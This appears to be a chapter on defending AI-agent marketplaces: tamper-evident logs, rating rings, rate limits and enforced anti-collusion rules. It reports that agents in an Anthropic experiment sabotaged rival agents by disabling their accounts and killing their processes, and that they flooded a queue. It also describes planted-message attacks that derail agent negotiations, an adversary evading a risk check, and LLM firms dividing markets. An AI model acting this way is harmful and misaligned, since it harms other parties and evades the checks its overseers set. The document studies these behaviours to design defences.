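The attackers in the simulated market never tampered with the ledger, but in a real market someone may. Suppose a seller, S, has sold three units of a good at 65, 62 and 64, and wants the next buyer's agent to believe that the going price is 95.

S could record a sale at 95 that never happened. It could change an existing entry from 62 to 95. It could open a second account, sell a unit to that account at 95 and buy it back. This is a sham trade, because the sale took place but no independent buyer paid the price. S could also delete the low-priced sales or never report them. A defence against one of these attacks may not work against the others.

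### Editing other people's posts

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how easy it can be to alter records after they are made, although its records were posts and votes, not deals. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz describes finding a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has rules about what each visitor may read or change. Moltbook's had none, so anyone with the key could read the login tokens of 1.5 million agents and post as any of them. The researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the same flaw independently, and 404 Media reported it.

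Wiz reported the problem on 31 January 2026. Moltbook's first fixes protected the tokens and private messages but still let anyone edit public posts without logging in. Early on 1 February, Wiz tested this by replacing the text of an existing post with a disclosure notice, and Moltbook closed the gap 13 minutes after Wiz had found it. But the flaw had existed before Wiz found it, and Wiz concluded that it cast doubt on every post, vote and reputation score from that period. On a market with the same flaw, a changed price or rating would look just like the original.

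### Three entries in a tamper-evident log

A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent changes, but it lets others detect them. It usually combines signatures with a hash chain.

Each party signs an entry with a private key that only it holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the private key's holder signed exactly that text. If S and its buyer both sign "one unit at 62", changing the price to 95 makes both signatures fail this check.

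Signatures alone don't reveal a deleted entry, because the signatures on the remaining entries are still valid. A hash chain addresses this by linking each entry to the one before it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and each fingerprint in the chain is computed from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. A toy version could start from 0 and, for each entry, multiply the previous fingerprint by 37, add the price and keep the last three digits.

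| Entry | Price | Calculation | Fingerprint | If someone changes 62 to 95 | If someone deletes entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 0 × 37 + 65 = 65 | 065 | 065 | 065 |
| 2 | 62 | 65 × 37 + 62 = 2,467 | 467 | 500 | – |
| 3 | 64 | 467 × 37 + 64 = 17,343 | 343 | 564 | 469 |

A buyer who wrote down 343 after the third sale can repeat the calculation later. A result of 564 or 469 means someone has changed the history. Real hash functions cover the whole entry, including the parties and the time, and make it practically impossible to find another text with the same fingerprint. The toy rule doesn't prevent such matches, since a price of 1,062 in entry 2 would also give 467.

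Someone other than the log's operator has to keep the latest fingerprint. Otherwise the operator could delete entry 2, recompute the chain and claim it had always ended in 469. An operator could also show buyers one history and sellers another, and the two groups would find out only by comparing fingerprints. An honest correction, such as cancelling a recorded deal, has to be a new entry, because editing the old one breaks the chain.

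Some attacks get past both techniques. If S and an accomplice sign a sale that never took place, the signatures are valid and the chain is intact. If everyone who holds the fingerprint 343 agrees to replace it, and S and its buyer sign a new version of entry 2, no outsider can detect the change. A sale that nobody submits leaves no gap in the chain. Removing the newest entry is almost as hard to detect, because the shorter chain, which ends in 467, is still valid, and only someone who had seen 343 would notice. A buyer with its own signed receipt can prove that a sale is missing, but will do so only if it has a reason to check.

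| Attack | Do signatures reveal it? | Does the hash chain reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| False entry in someone else's name | Yes, unless the attacker has their key | No |
| False entry signed by everyone it names | No | No |
| Later alteration | Yes, unless the signers help | Yes, if an outsider kept a fingerprint |
| Sham trade | No | No |
| Deletion of an earlier entry | No | Yes, if an outsider kept a fingerprint |
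| Entry never submitted | No | No |

If agents on Moltbook had signed their posts, the signatures would have revealed Wiz's edit, provided the agents kept their signing keys outside the database that held the login tokens. Keys in that database would have leaked with the tokens, and an attacker could then have signed anything it wrote.

### What a valid signature leaves out

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives agents a public registry where they can list themselves and rate each other. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that when a reviewer revokes a rating, the registry marks it as revoked but keeps it visible. Any longer document supporting a rating is stored off the blockchain, which records only the document's address and hash.

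A fingerprint can't recover a missing document or correct a wrong one. In *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) examined 980 ratings of early Ethereum agents. They could retrieve documents for 223 of the ratings, though some of the others may never have had one. The fingerprint matched in 198 cases. One of the matching documents described a real payment but named the wrong blockchain, so the match showed only that the document hadn't been changed.

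Signed deals have a similar limit. Sun and colleagues point out that a payment authorisation protects the terms an agent has agreed to, but not the process that led to the agreement. They analyse a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bicycle is worth 100 to one agent's principal and 90 to another's. If both agents bid those amounts, the winner pays 90. If a persuasive listing leads both to bid 15 too much, the same agent wins but pays 105, more than the bicycle is worth to its principal. The winner's signature on that payment would still be valid. A contract that followed Jules and Omar's pact in the vehicle market would also have looked normal, because it would have recorded the price and left out the agreement not to compete.

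The same problem affects the approval that releases money from escrow. Mao and colleagues warn that the evaluator agent that gives it is a new target for attackers. Sun and colleagues tested a draft escrow standard on tasks whose answers software could check. When the designated evaluator's approval was enough, the escrow paid for all 12 submissions that broke the terms and only 8 of the 16 that met them. When the contract also required a correct answer and let providers request the check themselves, it paid for all 16 submissions that met the terms and none of the 12 that broke them. Sun and colleagues constructed these cases deliberately, so the counts don't measure how often evaluators make mistakes. Payments for valid and invalid work can leave the same record, so an auditor who sees only "approved" can't tell whether a submission met the terms.

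### Redoing the work behind an entry

Zhao (2026), in *SYLVA*, proposes a market for agents' services that can check the work as well as the paperwork. In the test task, an invoice passes through four agents. They convert the currency, calculate the tariff, set aside a reserve for inventory risk and produce the payment voucher. Each job goes through these stages:

1. The customer puts the payment into escrow. Each provider has already put down a deposit, which was 1 credit in the simulation, where one step normally cost 0.01.
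2. Routing software chooses a provider for each step. A provider can decline work outside its field without penalty.
3. The provider signs a receipt that includes a fingerprint of the input it received.
4. The customer accepts or rejects the finished voucher. If the customer accepts, the escrow pays the providers.
5. If the customer rejects it, at least three other providers redo the disputed steps from the same inputs. If two-thirds of them agree on an answer that contradicts the original provider's, that provider forfeits part of its deposit to the customer. The other providers are still paid.

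The software also rechecks 5–10% of steps at random, because a customer may not notice a bad result.

The input fingerprints show which step went wrong. In one run, a tariff agent invented a tax of $115.38 when the correct figure was $134.98. The agent that calculated the reserve then used the wrong figure but made no error of its own. Redoing its step from the recorded input gives the same answer and clears it, while redoing the tariff step exposes the error. When Zhao had all four agents share the blame for every failure, false penalties on accurate providers rose from 2% to 22%, and the share of jobs completed fell from 83% to 14%.

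The larger the forfeit, the fewer random checks it takes to deter cheating without other safeguards. Suppose a provider invents an answer instead of doing the work, and loses both its fee and the forfeit whenever a check catches it. In the simulation the forfeit was eight times the fee, so cheating is unprofitable only if the software checks more than one step in nine, or about 11%. If it checks only 5–10% of steps, deterrence also depends on customers rejecting bad vouchers. In the blockchain version the forfeit is 25 times the fee, and checking about 4% of steps would be enough.

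Replay shows what the other providers agree on, which may be wrong. With three replays, two matching answers are enough to find a provider at fault, so a rival with two accounts among the three could take its deposit. The contract can check that each account has its own deposit, but not that each has a different owner. Honest providers can also agree on a wrong answer. Zhao acknowledges that after a change in the tariff rules, providers still using the old rate may outvote the first one to update.

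Adding judges may not help much if they make similar mistakes. When Sun and colleagues had committees of language models grade 72 unhelpful answers, the typical committee approved 44 or 45 of them by majority vote, whether it had one member or seven. Judging helpfulness is much vaguer than calculating a tariff, so judges may share fewer mistakes when they check invoices.

### Accounts that trade with and praise each other

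Sham trades are hard to catch because every entry in the record can be true. Public agent registries already have a serious problem with fake praise, often without a sham trade behind it. Xiong and colleagues collected more than 150,000 ratings from ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains, up to May 2026. More than 98% included neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. Owners can't rate their own agents from the same account, but they can easily open another to do so.

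| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents left with no ratings once theirs are removed | Median cost of a reputation-changing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

One top rating at these prices was enough to lift the typical rated agent's score above 90. The flagged shares are less certain than the costs, because the method relies on finding accounts that received their first money from the same source. It could also flag honest users if a platform paid their start-up costs. Identities are cheap to create as well, and on Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half of the total.

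SYLVA counters such rings by ignoring star ratings. Its router learns from whether customers accepted completed jobs, and the payment contract destroys part of every fee, so accounts that pass money in a circle lose some each time. Zhao tested this by flooding the 64-agent simulation with 120 copycats and 12 fake accounts. The copycats started with 4.9-star ratings and resold other providers' work at a markup, while the fake accounts traded with each other. In a market that ranked providers by rating, the original providers' share of revenue fell to almost zero. With SYLVA they kept 86%, and the fake accounts lost about 2.5 credits per 100 jobs.

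This result is good evidence that the router works against copycats, but much weaker evidence that it works against sham trading. For this test, the router had an extra penalty for high prices, which drives out copycats because they charge more. A ring that charged the normal price would avoid the penalty. The 86% also includes royalties that registered copycats had to pay; the router sent 77% of the work to genuine providers. A market that treats every star rating as true is also easy to outperform.

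Sham trades also cost far more in the simulation than on the blockchain. Each simulated sham trade cost 20% of a normal fee, but the deployed contract destroys only 1% of the fee. At 1%, the fake accounts would have lost about 0.13 credits per 100 jobs instead of 2.5. A thousand sham jobs at the usual fee would cost a ring a tenth of one provider's deposit, plus transaction charges.

A ring may pay that cost if the record brings in real customers. An owner who controls both the customer and the provider also controls the acceptance that the router learns from. A customer who runs its own router and relies on its own past jobs is fairly safe from this, but new routers can start from the public history of settled payments, which would include the sham jobs. Zhao's proof that copycats lose out applies only if they charge more for work that is no better, so it doesn't cover a ring of this kind.

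The other tests have gaps too. In the simulation, SYLVA completed 82% of jobs, compared with 26% for a single general-purpose agent. With a real language model, SYLVA completed 98% and a single model completed none, but the single model had no access to the private tariff rules it needed. The language-model tests used one DeepSeek model and 24 invoices, and did not repeat the flood of fake accounts. In both sets of tests, the simulation supplied the expected answers used in replays, and software gave the verdicts in place of customers. Separate providers carried out a replay in one dispute, as part of 19 transactions on a test network. The tests therefore do not prove that replay works when the providers have their own interests, or that sham trading fails when a ring sets out to fool the router.

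### Limiting what a fake reputation can cost

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much honest agents can lose to fake accounts. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it has dealt with. It can pay a stranger only if a chain of such links connects them and has enough unused trust for the payment. Suppose honest agents have two links to a cheat's accounts, each worth 10. The cheat can create thousands more accounts and have them vouch for each other without limit, but honest agents will never have more than 20 at risk. Good feedback on a payment restores the trust it used, and bad feedback removes that trust permanently.

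In simulations based partly on Ethereum transactions, losses stayed within the limit with as many as 10,000 fake accounts. A cheat could still earn trust by behaving well and then default, but it could take only what honest agents had extended to it. It could also pose as a customer and use up honest sellers' trust with unfair complaints. Zhang and colleagues cap this damage in proportion to what the cheat has already paid honest sellers. With chains of at most four links, for instance, the cheat can destroy at most three units of trust between honest agents for each unit it has paid.

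The system needs a trustworthy group of agents to start the network, and honest newcomers are trusted little at first. Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is too much for a purchase of a few cents. Even so, a limit on losses seems to be the better protection against sham trades, because it doesn't depend on recognising them.

### How much of the record to show

Most of these checks need someone to see information that traders would prefer to keep private. A hash chain can limit this exposure, because an operator can publish the fingerprints and show the entries only to an auditor. But if a fingerprint is computed from a price alone, the price is easy to guess. A rival who knows that it is a whole number from 60 to 100 needs to try at most 41 values. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to each entry before computing the fingerprint, and to reveal that number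 only in an audit.

Replay spreads information further. In SYLVA, providers can keep their own methods secret, but redoing a step means showing the customer's data to at least three of the original provider's competitors. Sun and colleagues treat confidentiality and verifiable evidence as separate requirements for this reason. Of the 12 agent-commerce systems and standards they assessed, eight provided some of the evidence needed to reconstruct a decision, and none provided all of it. Cryptographic proofs can help with some tasks. For example, a provider can prove that it sorted a list correctly without revealing the list, but that proof doesn't show why a buyer's agent agreed to the price.

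Explaining the price requires the negotiation messages, which are the most sensitive part of the record. They may reveal the most a buyer would pay, and agents may include even more damaging information. The Moltbook flaw exposed 4,060 private conversations between agents, some containing working credentials for other companies' services. For most markets, a reasonable compromise is to publish fingerprints to everyone, give the full terms to the parties, and open the messages to an independent auditor only in a dispute. However, the auditor is another record keeper who could leak or collude, and ordinary buyers cannot check whether a seller has quoted only its most expensive sales.

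Publishing every price would give buyers that chance, but it would also help cartels police their members. Delayed or averaged prices would make it harder to identify a member that undercut the agreed price. They would still give sellers a number to copy, as the last recorded price did in Cahyono's auction.

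## Flooding the bargaining process and limiting requests

Agents can overwhelm a market with requests without tampering with its records. In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of the agents' 2.4 million job requests.

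### Overload with and without an attacker

Nobody in this experiment set out to stop the queue. Anthropic attributes the flood to the conformity it also saw in its pricing game, but self-interest could have the same result. Suppose a queue picks the next job at random from the requests it receives. If two agents each send one request a second, each gets half the places. If one starts sending 30 a second, it gets 30 places out of 31. If the other does the same, each gets half again, but the queue has to handle 60 requests a second instead of 2. Neither agent can then go back to one request a second on its own without losing nearly all its places, so a rule limiting requests has to apply to both.

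A small number of agents could cause this much traffic. One program that polls 30 times a second sends 108,000 requests an hour, so 22 of them would send 2.4 million in about an hour. Anthropic doesn't give the number of agents or the length of the run. It also doesn't say how many jobs the system accepted when agents polled less, so the figures show that a huge number of requests were wasted but not how many jobs the polling displaced.

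A denial-of-service attack is a deliberate overload of this kind. A buyer whose offers go unanswered may not be able to tell an attack from an accident. The remedy depends on which it is, because an agent that overloads a queue by accident uses its own account and has no reason to hide, while an attacker will look for a way around any limit.

Some cases fall in between, because agents block each other on purpose but only to finish an ordinary task. Anthropic also gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, agents began to sabotage their rivals, such as by disabling their accounts or running scripts that kept killing their processes. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never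 settled. The agents had far more control over the shared machine than a marketplace would give its traders.

For the queue, Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, though it says this would depend on the agents' prompts and motives and on how readily the model cooperates. In a market, a forum could also help competitors collude, since the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game needed only a private channel to agree on price floors. Software could enforce a limit without requiring competitors to talk to each other.

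### What a negotiation can run out of

Besides bandwidth, a negotiation uses computation, the other side's attention, stock and sometimes a person's approval, and a few messages can exhaust some of these.

Computation is the resource most similar to bandwidth. A sender can produce a thousand offers from one template, but the recipient's agent has to run a language model on every offer to find out whether it is serious. Attention is even scarcer, because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once and a human salesperson can follow only a few conversations.

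Stock can run out after very few requests, as with the bait proposals in the simulated market and the hypothetical assistant that books every restaurant in town. The length of a hold matters more than the number of requests. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes rules and software for agents that spend their principals' money. By default, a negotiation under these rules ends after 10 rounds or 24 hours. The rules set no shorter deadline for signing the commitment to pay after an agent accepts a deal, and leave that to the application's developer. A seller that takes a bicycle off the market when a buyer's agent accepts could therefore wait most of a day without getting a signature. A fake buyer could keep the bicycle off sale with about one acceptance a day, which no reasonable cap on requests would stop. A shorter hold or a small deposit would work better.

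Wang discusses human approval more than any other resource. AESP runs every payment through eight checks, including a spending limit, a list of approved recipients and a review of the first payment. If a payment fails a check, AESP asks the principal to approve it, and the request lapses after 30 minutes without an answer. Wang warns of approval fatigue, in which a person facing too many requests starts approving them without reading them carefully.

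Wang's example is 50 requests in 30 minutes, which leaves 36 seconds for each. Suppose all 50 arrive together and a careful decision takes two minutes. The principal can deal with 15 before the other 35 lapse. Letting them lapse blocks any genuine purchases among them, and approving them unread may let a fraudulent one through. The principal can also freeze the agent, but that rejects every pending request, including the genuine ones. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from trading succeeds whether the requests lapse or the principal freezes the agent.

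An attacker who controls the agent may need only valid requests. In Wang's sample policy, the agent may spend up to 100 per payment and 500 per day. Five valid payments of 100 can use up the daily budget within seconds, and every later purchase that day goes to the principal for approval.

AESP lets the software mark requests as urgent, but it doesn't cap review requests or detect when a principal has stopped reading them. Wang leaves both features to future work. The paper proposes tests of the system but reports no results, so its example of 50 requests is only an illustration of the problem, not evidence of how people respond. A cap would be easy to add, but the software would need a rule for requests above it. Refusing them would protect the principal's money but also block some genuine purchases.

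### Stopping a deal without a flood

An attacker can also block an agreement through what it tells the agents. *WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that each served a different user and had private files. In the bargaining tasks, a buyer, a seller and a finance approver had to agree on a deal and record the same item, quantity, price and approval number. The other tasks covered auctions, travel bookings, software fixes, hospital cases and investment decisions.

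The researchers ran each task once without an attacker and once with each of four kinds of attack. The "collaboration" attack added material, such as an extra message or a planted file, to block an agreement or steer the agents to the wrong one. It could not change the outcome directly, so it worked only if the agents acted on that material. A judge model, GPT-5.2, then read the record and decided whether the attack had caused the intended harm.

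| Model | Collaboration attacks judged successful | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 61% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 48% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 13% | 32% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Qwen3 32B | 15% | 21% | 17% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 17% | 20% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen3 235B (attack results incomplete) | 44% | 29% | 41% |

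The attacks succeeded in 170 runs, or 18% of those the judge scored. This kind of attack succeeded least often of the four, while forged or missing approvals did harm most often. The rates pool all six kinds of task, so they are only a rough guide to bargaining.

The 18% probably overstates how many agreements the attack prevented. Excluding Qwen3 235B, the models completed 38% of tasks without an attack and 34% with it, a drop of only 4 percentage points, although the judge found a successful attack in 15% of runs. Presumably, some of the negotiations that the attack derailed would have failed anyway. Not counting the incomplete row, three models completed more tasks under attack than without one, which suggests that results vary a good deal by chance between runs.

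The judge seems reasonably reliable. It found a successful attack in under 1% of the runs that had none. Two of the researchers labelled 200 runs covering all four kinds of attack, and the judge agreed with them fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

In one auction with Claude Opus 4.1, the attack led the buyers to coordinate on bids below the lowest price the seller could accept, so nobody bought anything. In Agrawal and colleagues' double auction, the sellers who held out for high prices also lost trades. An attacker who wants to stop a market could therefore encourage a cartel to push for prices the other side won't accept. A cap on requests would not prevent this, since a few persuasive messages may be enough.

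### Fourteen negotiations for one purchase

A buyer can also burden sellers simply by shopping around. Copying an agent costs little, so a buyer who wants one item can start negotiations with many sellers at once. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, calculate how many negotiations are best for a buyer that has time for only one round of them before a deadline. The buyer's average profit in their model is

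(V − b)S − L(1 − S) − κm − δ(mq − S).

The buyer contacts m sellers and offers each a price b. Each seller accepts with probability q, so the probability that at least one accepts is S = 1 − (1 − q)^m. The item is worth V to the buyer, and failing to get it costs L. Each negotiation costs κ, and each acceptance after the first costs δ because the buyer has to cancel it.

In one of Xu and Zhu's examples, scaled here so that the average seller's lowest acceptable price is 100, V is 140, L is 20, κ is 1 and δ is 5. Sellers' lowest acceptable prices are spread evenly from about 39 to 161. The table's profits for 1 and 14 sellers come from Xu and Zhu, and those for 5 and 10 are calculated from their formula.

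| Sellers contacted | Best price to offer | Chance of getting the item | Buyer's average profit | Sellers who accept but lose the sale, per purchase | Chance that a negotiation ends in a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 9.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 73 | 81% | 41.9 | 0.6 | 16% |
| 10 | 62 | 88% | 50.6 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 14 | 58 | 90% | 51.9 | 1.2 | 6% |

The buyer does best when it asks fourteen sellers. It can then offer each seller much less and still expect to find one who accepts. When Xu and Zhu simulated a million such orders, two or more sellers accepted in about 65% of them.

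Sellers bear much of the burden. At least 13 of the 14 negotiations end without a sale, and a seller who makes one gets 58, whereas a buyer with a single negotiator would have offered 100. The model accounts for the sellers' wasted time only if it is included in κ or δ. Xu and Zhu acknowledge the risk of spam and accidental commitments. They recommend limiting how often a buyer may contact sellers, requiring cooldown periods between contacts, and including the demand on sellers' attention in κ.

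A limit on contacts would cost the buyer little in this example, because most of the benefit of shopping around comes from the first few sellers. With a limit of ten sellers, the buyer's profit falls from 51.9 to 50.6. With a limit of five, it loses about a fifth of its profit, but only half as many sellers have an acceptance cancelled.

Charging for each negotiation has a similar effect. In a market with slightly less varied prices, Xu and Zhu found that raising the cost per negotiation, κ, from 0.1 to 6 cut the buyer's best number of negotiations from 20 to 4. By their formula, the buyer's best price to offer rises from about 60 to 82, so the remaining sellers get better terms. Unlike a cap on each account, a charge can't be avoided by opening more accounts, because 20 negotiations cost the same whether they come from one account or 20.

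Xu and Zhu did not run any language models, and their example assumes that sellers' lowest prices are independent. If one seller's refusal makes others likely to refuse too, contacting more sellers helps less. When their lowest prices were strongly correlated, the best number of sellers to contact fell from 14 to 4. The result also depends on the deadline. Xu and Zhu note that if a buyer could quickly and cheaply try again after a refusal, contacting sellers one at a time would be at least as good as contacting them all at once. A market could therefore spare sellers some work by giving buyers more time.

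### Ten requests at once, then one a minute

A rate limit caps how many requests one party may make in a given time. In a common design, each account starts with a fixed number of tokens and uses one for each request. The system replaces used tokens at a steady rate, up to the starting number, so a trader can make a short burst of requests but can't sustain that rate.

Suppose a market gives each account ten tokens and returns one a minute, and each request uses one token. If an attacker sends 500 requests at once from one account, the market accepts ten and refuses 490. Getting the rest through from that account would take more than eight hours. The attacker then opens 50 new accounts and sends ten requests from each, and the market accepts all 500.

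| Source of the burst | Accepted at once | Refused | Most the market will accept in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 10 | 490 | 60 |
| 50 accounts | 500 | 0 | 3,000 |

Every account in the second case stays within the limit, so the market accepts the whole burst. It would also accept 50 times as many requests in the following hour.

The limit would have worked much better on Anthropic's queue. A program that polled 30 times a second would have had at most 70 requests accepted in its first hour, instead of 108,000. The agents in that experiment had no reason to open extra accounts, but an agent trying to get its job through might do so once it hit a limit.

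Extra accounts are cheap on some existing networks, as the bulk registrations on Ethereum showed. A market can apply the limit to something harder to multiply, such as a verified principal or a deposit. If opening an account requires a deposit of 20, the 50-account attack ties up 1,000. But the deposit also keeps out small traders who can't spare 20, and a well-funded attacker may be willing to put up 1,000 to close a rival's market for a day.

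A cap on total requests across the market works without identifying who sent each request, but an attacker can use it to shut others out. Suppose the market accepts 100 requests at a time and chooses them at random. If five genuine requests arrive with 500 fake ones, on average only about one of the five gets in. The server keeps running, but most genuine traders can't bargain. An attacker can also shut traders out by triggering a circuit breaker, which automatically pauses the whole market.

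### A check that remembers earlier requests

A plain rate limit treats a request to see a price the same as a request to transfer money. In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) proposes a check that scores the risk of each action before the agent takes it, taking the agent's recent history into account. The check can approve the action, refuse it or escalate it for further review.

Fernandez compared this with a stateless check, which uses the same scoring but ignores earlier requests. Both received 500 requests for financial transfers, each valid on its own and with a risk score of 35. The stateless check approved all 500. The check with memory allowed two without review, began escalating requests at about the third and began refusing them at about the eleventh.

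This result convincingly shows that controlling repeated behaviour requires a memory, but it is a weak test of this particular design. A check that can't count requests will never detect repetition, however it scores them. The ordinary rate limit in the earlier example does count requests, and would have stopped 490 of the same 500. The new check's main advantage is that it can react gradually and treat risky actions more strictly. The result also doesn't show whether the refusals were right. If a company's agent had 500 genuine suppliers to pay, the check would have stopped nearly all of the payments.

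#### False denials and their fix

An earlier version of the protocol had a clearer fault. It counted all of an agent's requests together, whatever their purpose. Suppose a buyer's agent looks up bicycle prices several hundred times and then tries to pay for one bicycle. The harmless lookups raise the agent's risk score, so the check may refuse the payment even though it is the agent's only one. Fernandez reproduced this kind of false denial in a test. The stateless check would not have caused it, because it keeps no record of the lookups.

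The newer version keeps a separate count for each combination of agent (who is acting), capability (the kind of action) and resource (what the action affects), so price lookups no longer count against a payment. In a further test, an agent that repeated the same action on the same resource was still refused at the same point as before.

Narrower counts make it easier for an agent to send a flood of requests without raising any single count very far. If an agent sends two requests to each of 250 sellers, and the check counts each seller as a separate resource, no count goes above two. The check may then approve all 500 requests unless another part of the risk score rises. The parallel negotiations in Xu and Zhu's model follow a similar pattern, with few messages to each seller but many in total. A market that wants to protect sellers' attention would need a second count of how many sellers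 each buyer has contacted.

#### Many agents, and attackers who know the rules

Fernandez also tested groups of agents making the same kind of request on a shared resource. Each agent got exactly two approvals, so a group of N agents got 2N. Fernandez presents this as a safeguard, because a group gets no more than its members would get separately. However, one person could use fake identities to control all N agents and get all 2N approvals.

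This could go wrong when the burst of 500 requests comes from 50 accounts, each sending ten. If the check treats every account as it treated the single agent, it approves two requests from each, escalates about eight and refuses none. In total, 100 requests are approved and about 400 go to review, whereas a single account would have caused only about eight reviews. If people do the reviewing, splitting the burst turns it into an approval-fatigue attack.

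An attacker who knows the scoring formula can also stay below its limits. In another test, Fernandez gave an adversary complete knowledge of the formula, and the adversary kept every request within policy until the check no longer intervened. A separate monitor that tracked how often the check intervened detected the change three batches of requests before interventions stopped. This is a useful early warning, but refusals can also fall because agents have started to behave better.

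The check itself needs protection from floods, because it has to look up each agent's history. A decision takes less than a microsecond when the history is in fast memory, and the software handled 920,000 requests a second with ten processes running in parallel. When Fernandez added a 5-millisecond delay to the history store, capacity fell to 470 requests a second. Sixteen programs each polling 30 times a second would exceed that. Once an agent enters a cooldown period after too many refusals, the check can turn it away about ten times faster than it can make a full decision.

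### What stricter waiting rules cost

A buyer can also set rules for how many offers it waits for before deciding. Waiting for more offers may get a better price, but it takes longer and generates more messages. In *LLM-X*, Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026) measured this on a message exchange for personal agents. One agent, Alice, sent calls for proposals to 5, 9 or 12 others, which replied with offers.

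The researchers compared three policies for when to stop waiting for offers. Their paper describes the low and medium policies inconsistently, but in the test set-up, the low policy closed a round early after a timeout, the medium policy accepted the first valid offer, and the high policy waited for all offers. The policies do not determine how strictly the exchange screens requests.

| Policy | Agents replying | Calls | Offers | Offers per call | Average delay |
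|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 3 | 15 | 5 | 1–3 ms |
| Low | 9 | 3 | 27 | 9 | 4–5 ms |
| Low | 12 | 3 | 36 | 12 | 5–7 ms |
| Medium | 5 | 6 | 30 | 5 | 3–4 ms |
| Medium | 9 | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 5 ms |
| Medium | 12 | 6 | 36 | 6 | 4–6 ms |

Under the low policy, every agent replied to every call, so the number of offers grew in proportion to the number of agents. Under the medium policy, some rounds ended early, and with 9 or 12 agents each call received half as many offers. Lorenzoni and colleagues report that the high policy produced complete rounds but increased delay and the number of messages. They also ran the exchange for up to 12 hours and found that delays stayed within bounds.

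The differences in the table are only a few milliseconds, measured over three or six calls. The agents were Python scripts that stood in for language models, and none of them sent hostile traffic. A language model can take seconds to write an offer, so the delays are a poor guide to how long a real round would take. The number of messages is more likely to be similar with language models, because a call to 12 agents can produce 12 offers whatever software writes them.

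The strictest rule, waiting for every offer, would be risky under hostile traffic because the buyer then depends on the slowest seller. Even without an attack, if each of 12 sellers independently answers within a minute 95% of the time, all 12 do so only 54% of the time. A single seller can stall the whole round by never answering, and a rate limit can't catch it because it sends no messages. A firm deadline prevents this, but the buyer will sometimes miss the best offer because it arrived late.

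## A written ban compared with enforced penalties

A ban on collusion written into a prompt works only if the agent follows it, whereas software can enforce a rate limit by refusing the extra requests. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared such a ban with fines that software automatically imposed on firms that appeared to be dividing a market between them.

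### Two firms and two products

Firms in Cournot competition choose how much to produce, and their total output determines the price, whereas the Bertrand sellers in the earlier pricing games set prices directly. Economists have used the Cournot model for commodities such as crude oil and coal. Market division is collusion in which each firm takes one part of a market and leaves the rest to its rivals.

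Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues replicated an experiment from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024). In the experiment, two firms each make products A and B. Each product's price is 100 minus half the number of units of it that the firms produce in total. Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while Firm 2 can make A for 50 and B for 40.

If the firms act independently, each chooses its best quantity given the other's. For product A, Firm 1's best quantity is 60 minus half of Firm 2's, and Firm 2's is 50 minus half of Firm 1's. Both conditions hold when Firm 1 makes 46.7 units and Firm 2 makes 26.7. For product B, the firms' quantities are swapped. The table compares this competitive outcome with one in which each firm makes only the product that costs it less.

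| | Units of its cheaper product, per firm | Units of the other product | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 2,689 |
| Market division | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Dividing the market by product earns each firm 356 more per round than competing, and costs buyers 889. A firm that resumed selling its rival's product could make an extra 200 in one round. But if the rival responded by competing again, the firm would lose 356 in every later round, so a patient firm keeps to its own product.

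Lin and colleagues' agents could not communicate, but in a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up with a monopoly in one product, and buyers' gain fell to about 73% of the competitive level. Many of the six models tested could divide the market, but only a few also cut production enough to hurt buyers. The prompt made division more likely because it included a suggestion that producing very little or none of a product might be justified if that raised profit.

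### Three sets of rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested six pairs of agents built on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three pairs both agents used the same model, and in the other three they used different models. Each pair ran 15 times under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime.

- **No governance.** The prompt told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit.
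- **Written ban.** The prompt also prohibited coordinating quantities, dividing products and restricting output. It warned that someone might monitor the firm's decisions, but nobody punished violations.
- **Enforced rulebook.** A public file listed the statuses a firm could have, the penalties, and the ways back to good standing. One program looked for violations and another applied the rules. The second program also kept a log to which it could only add, and each entry included a fingerprint of the rulebook in force.

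The detector relied partly on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms, it ranges from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. In the example, it is 0.54 under competition and 1 under full division.

### From a violation back to good standing

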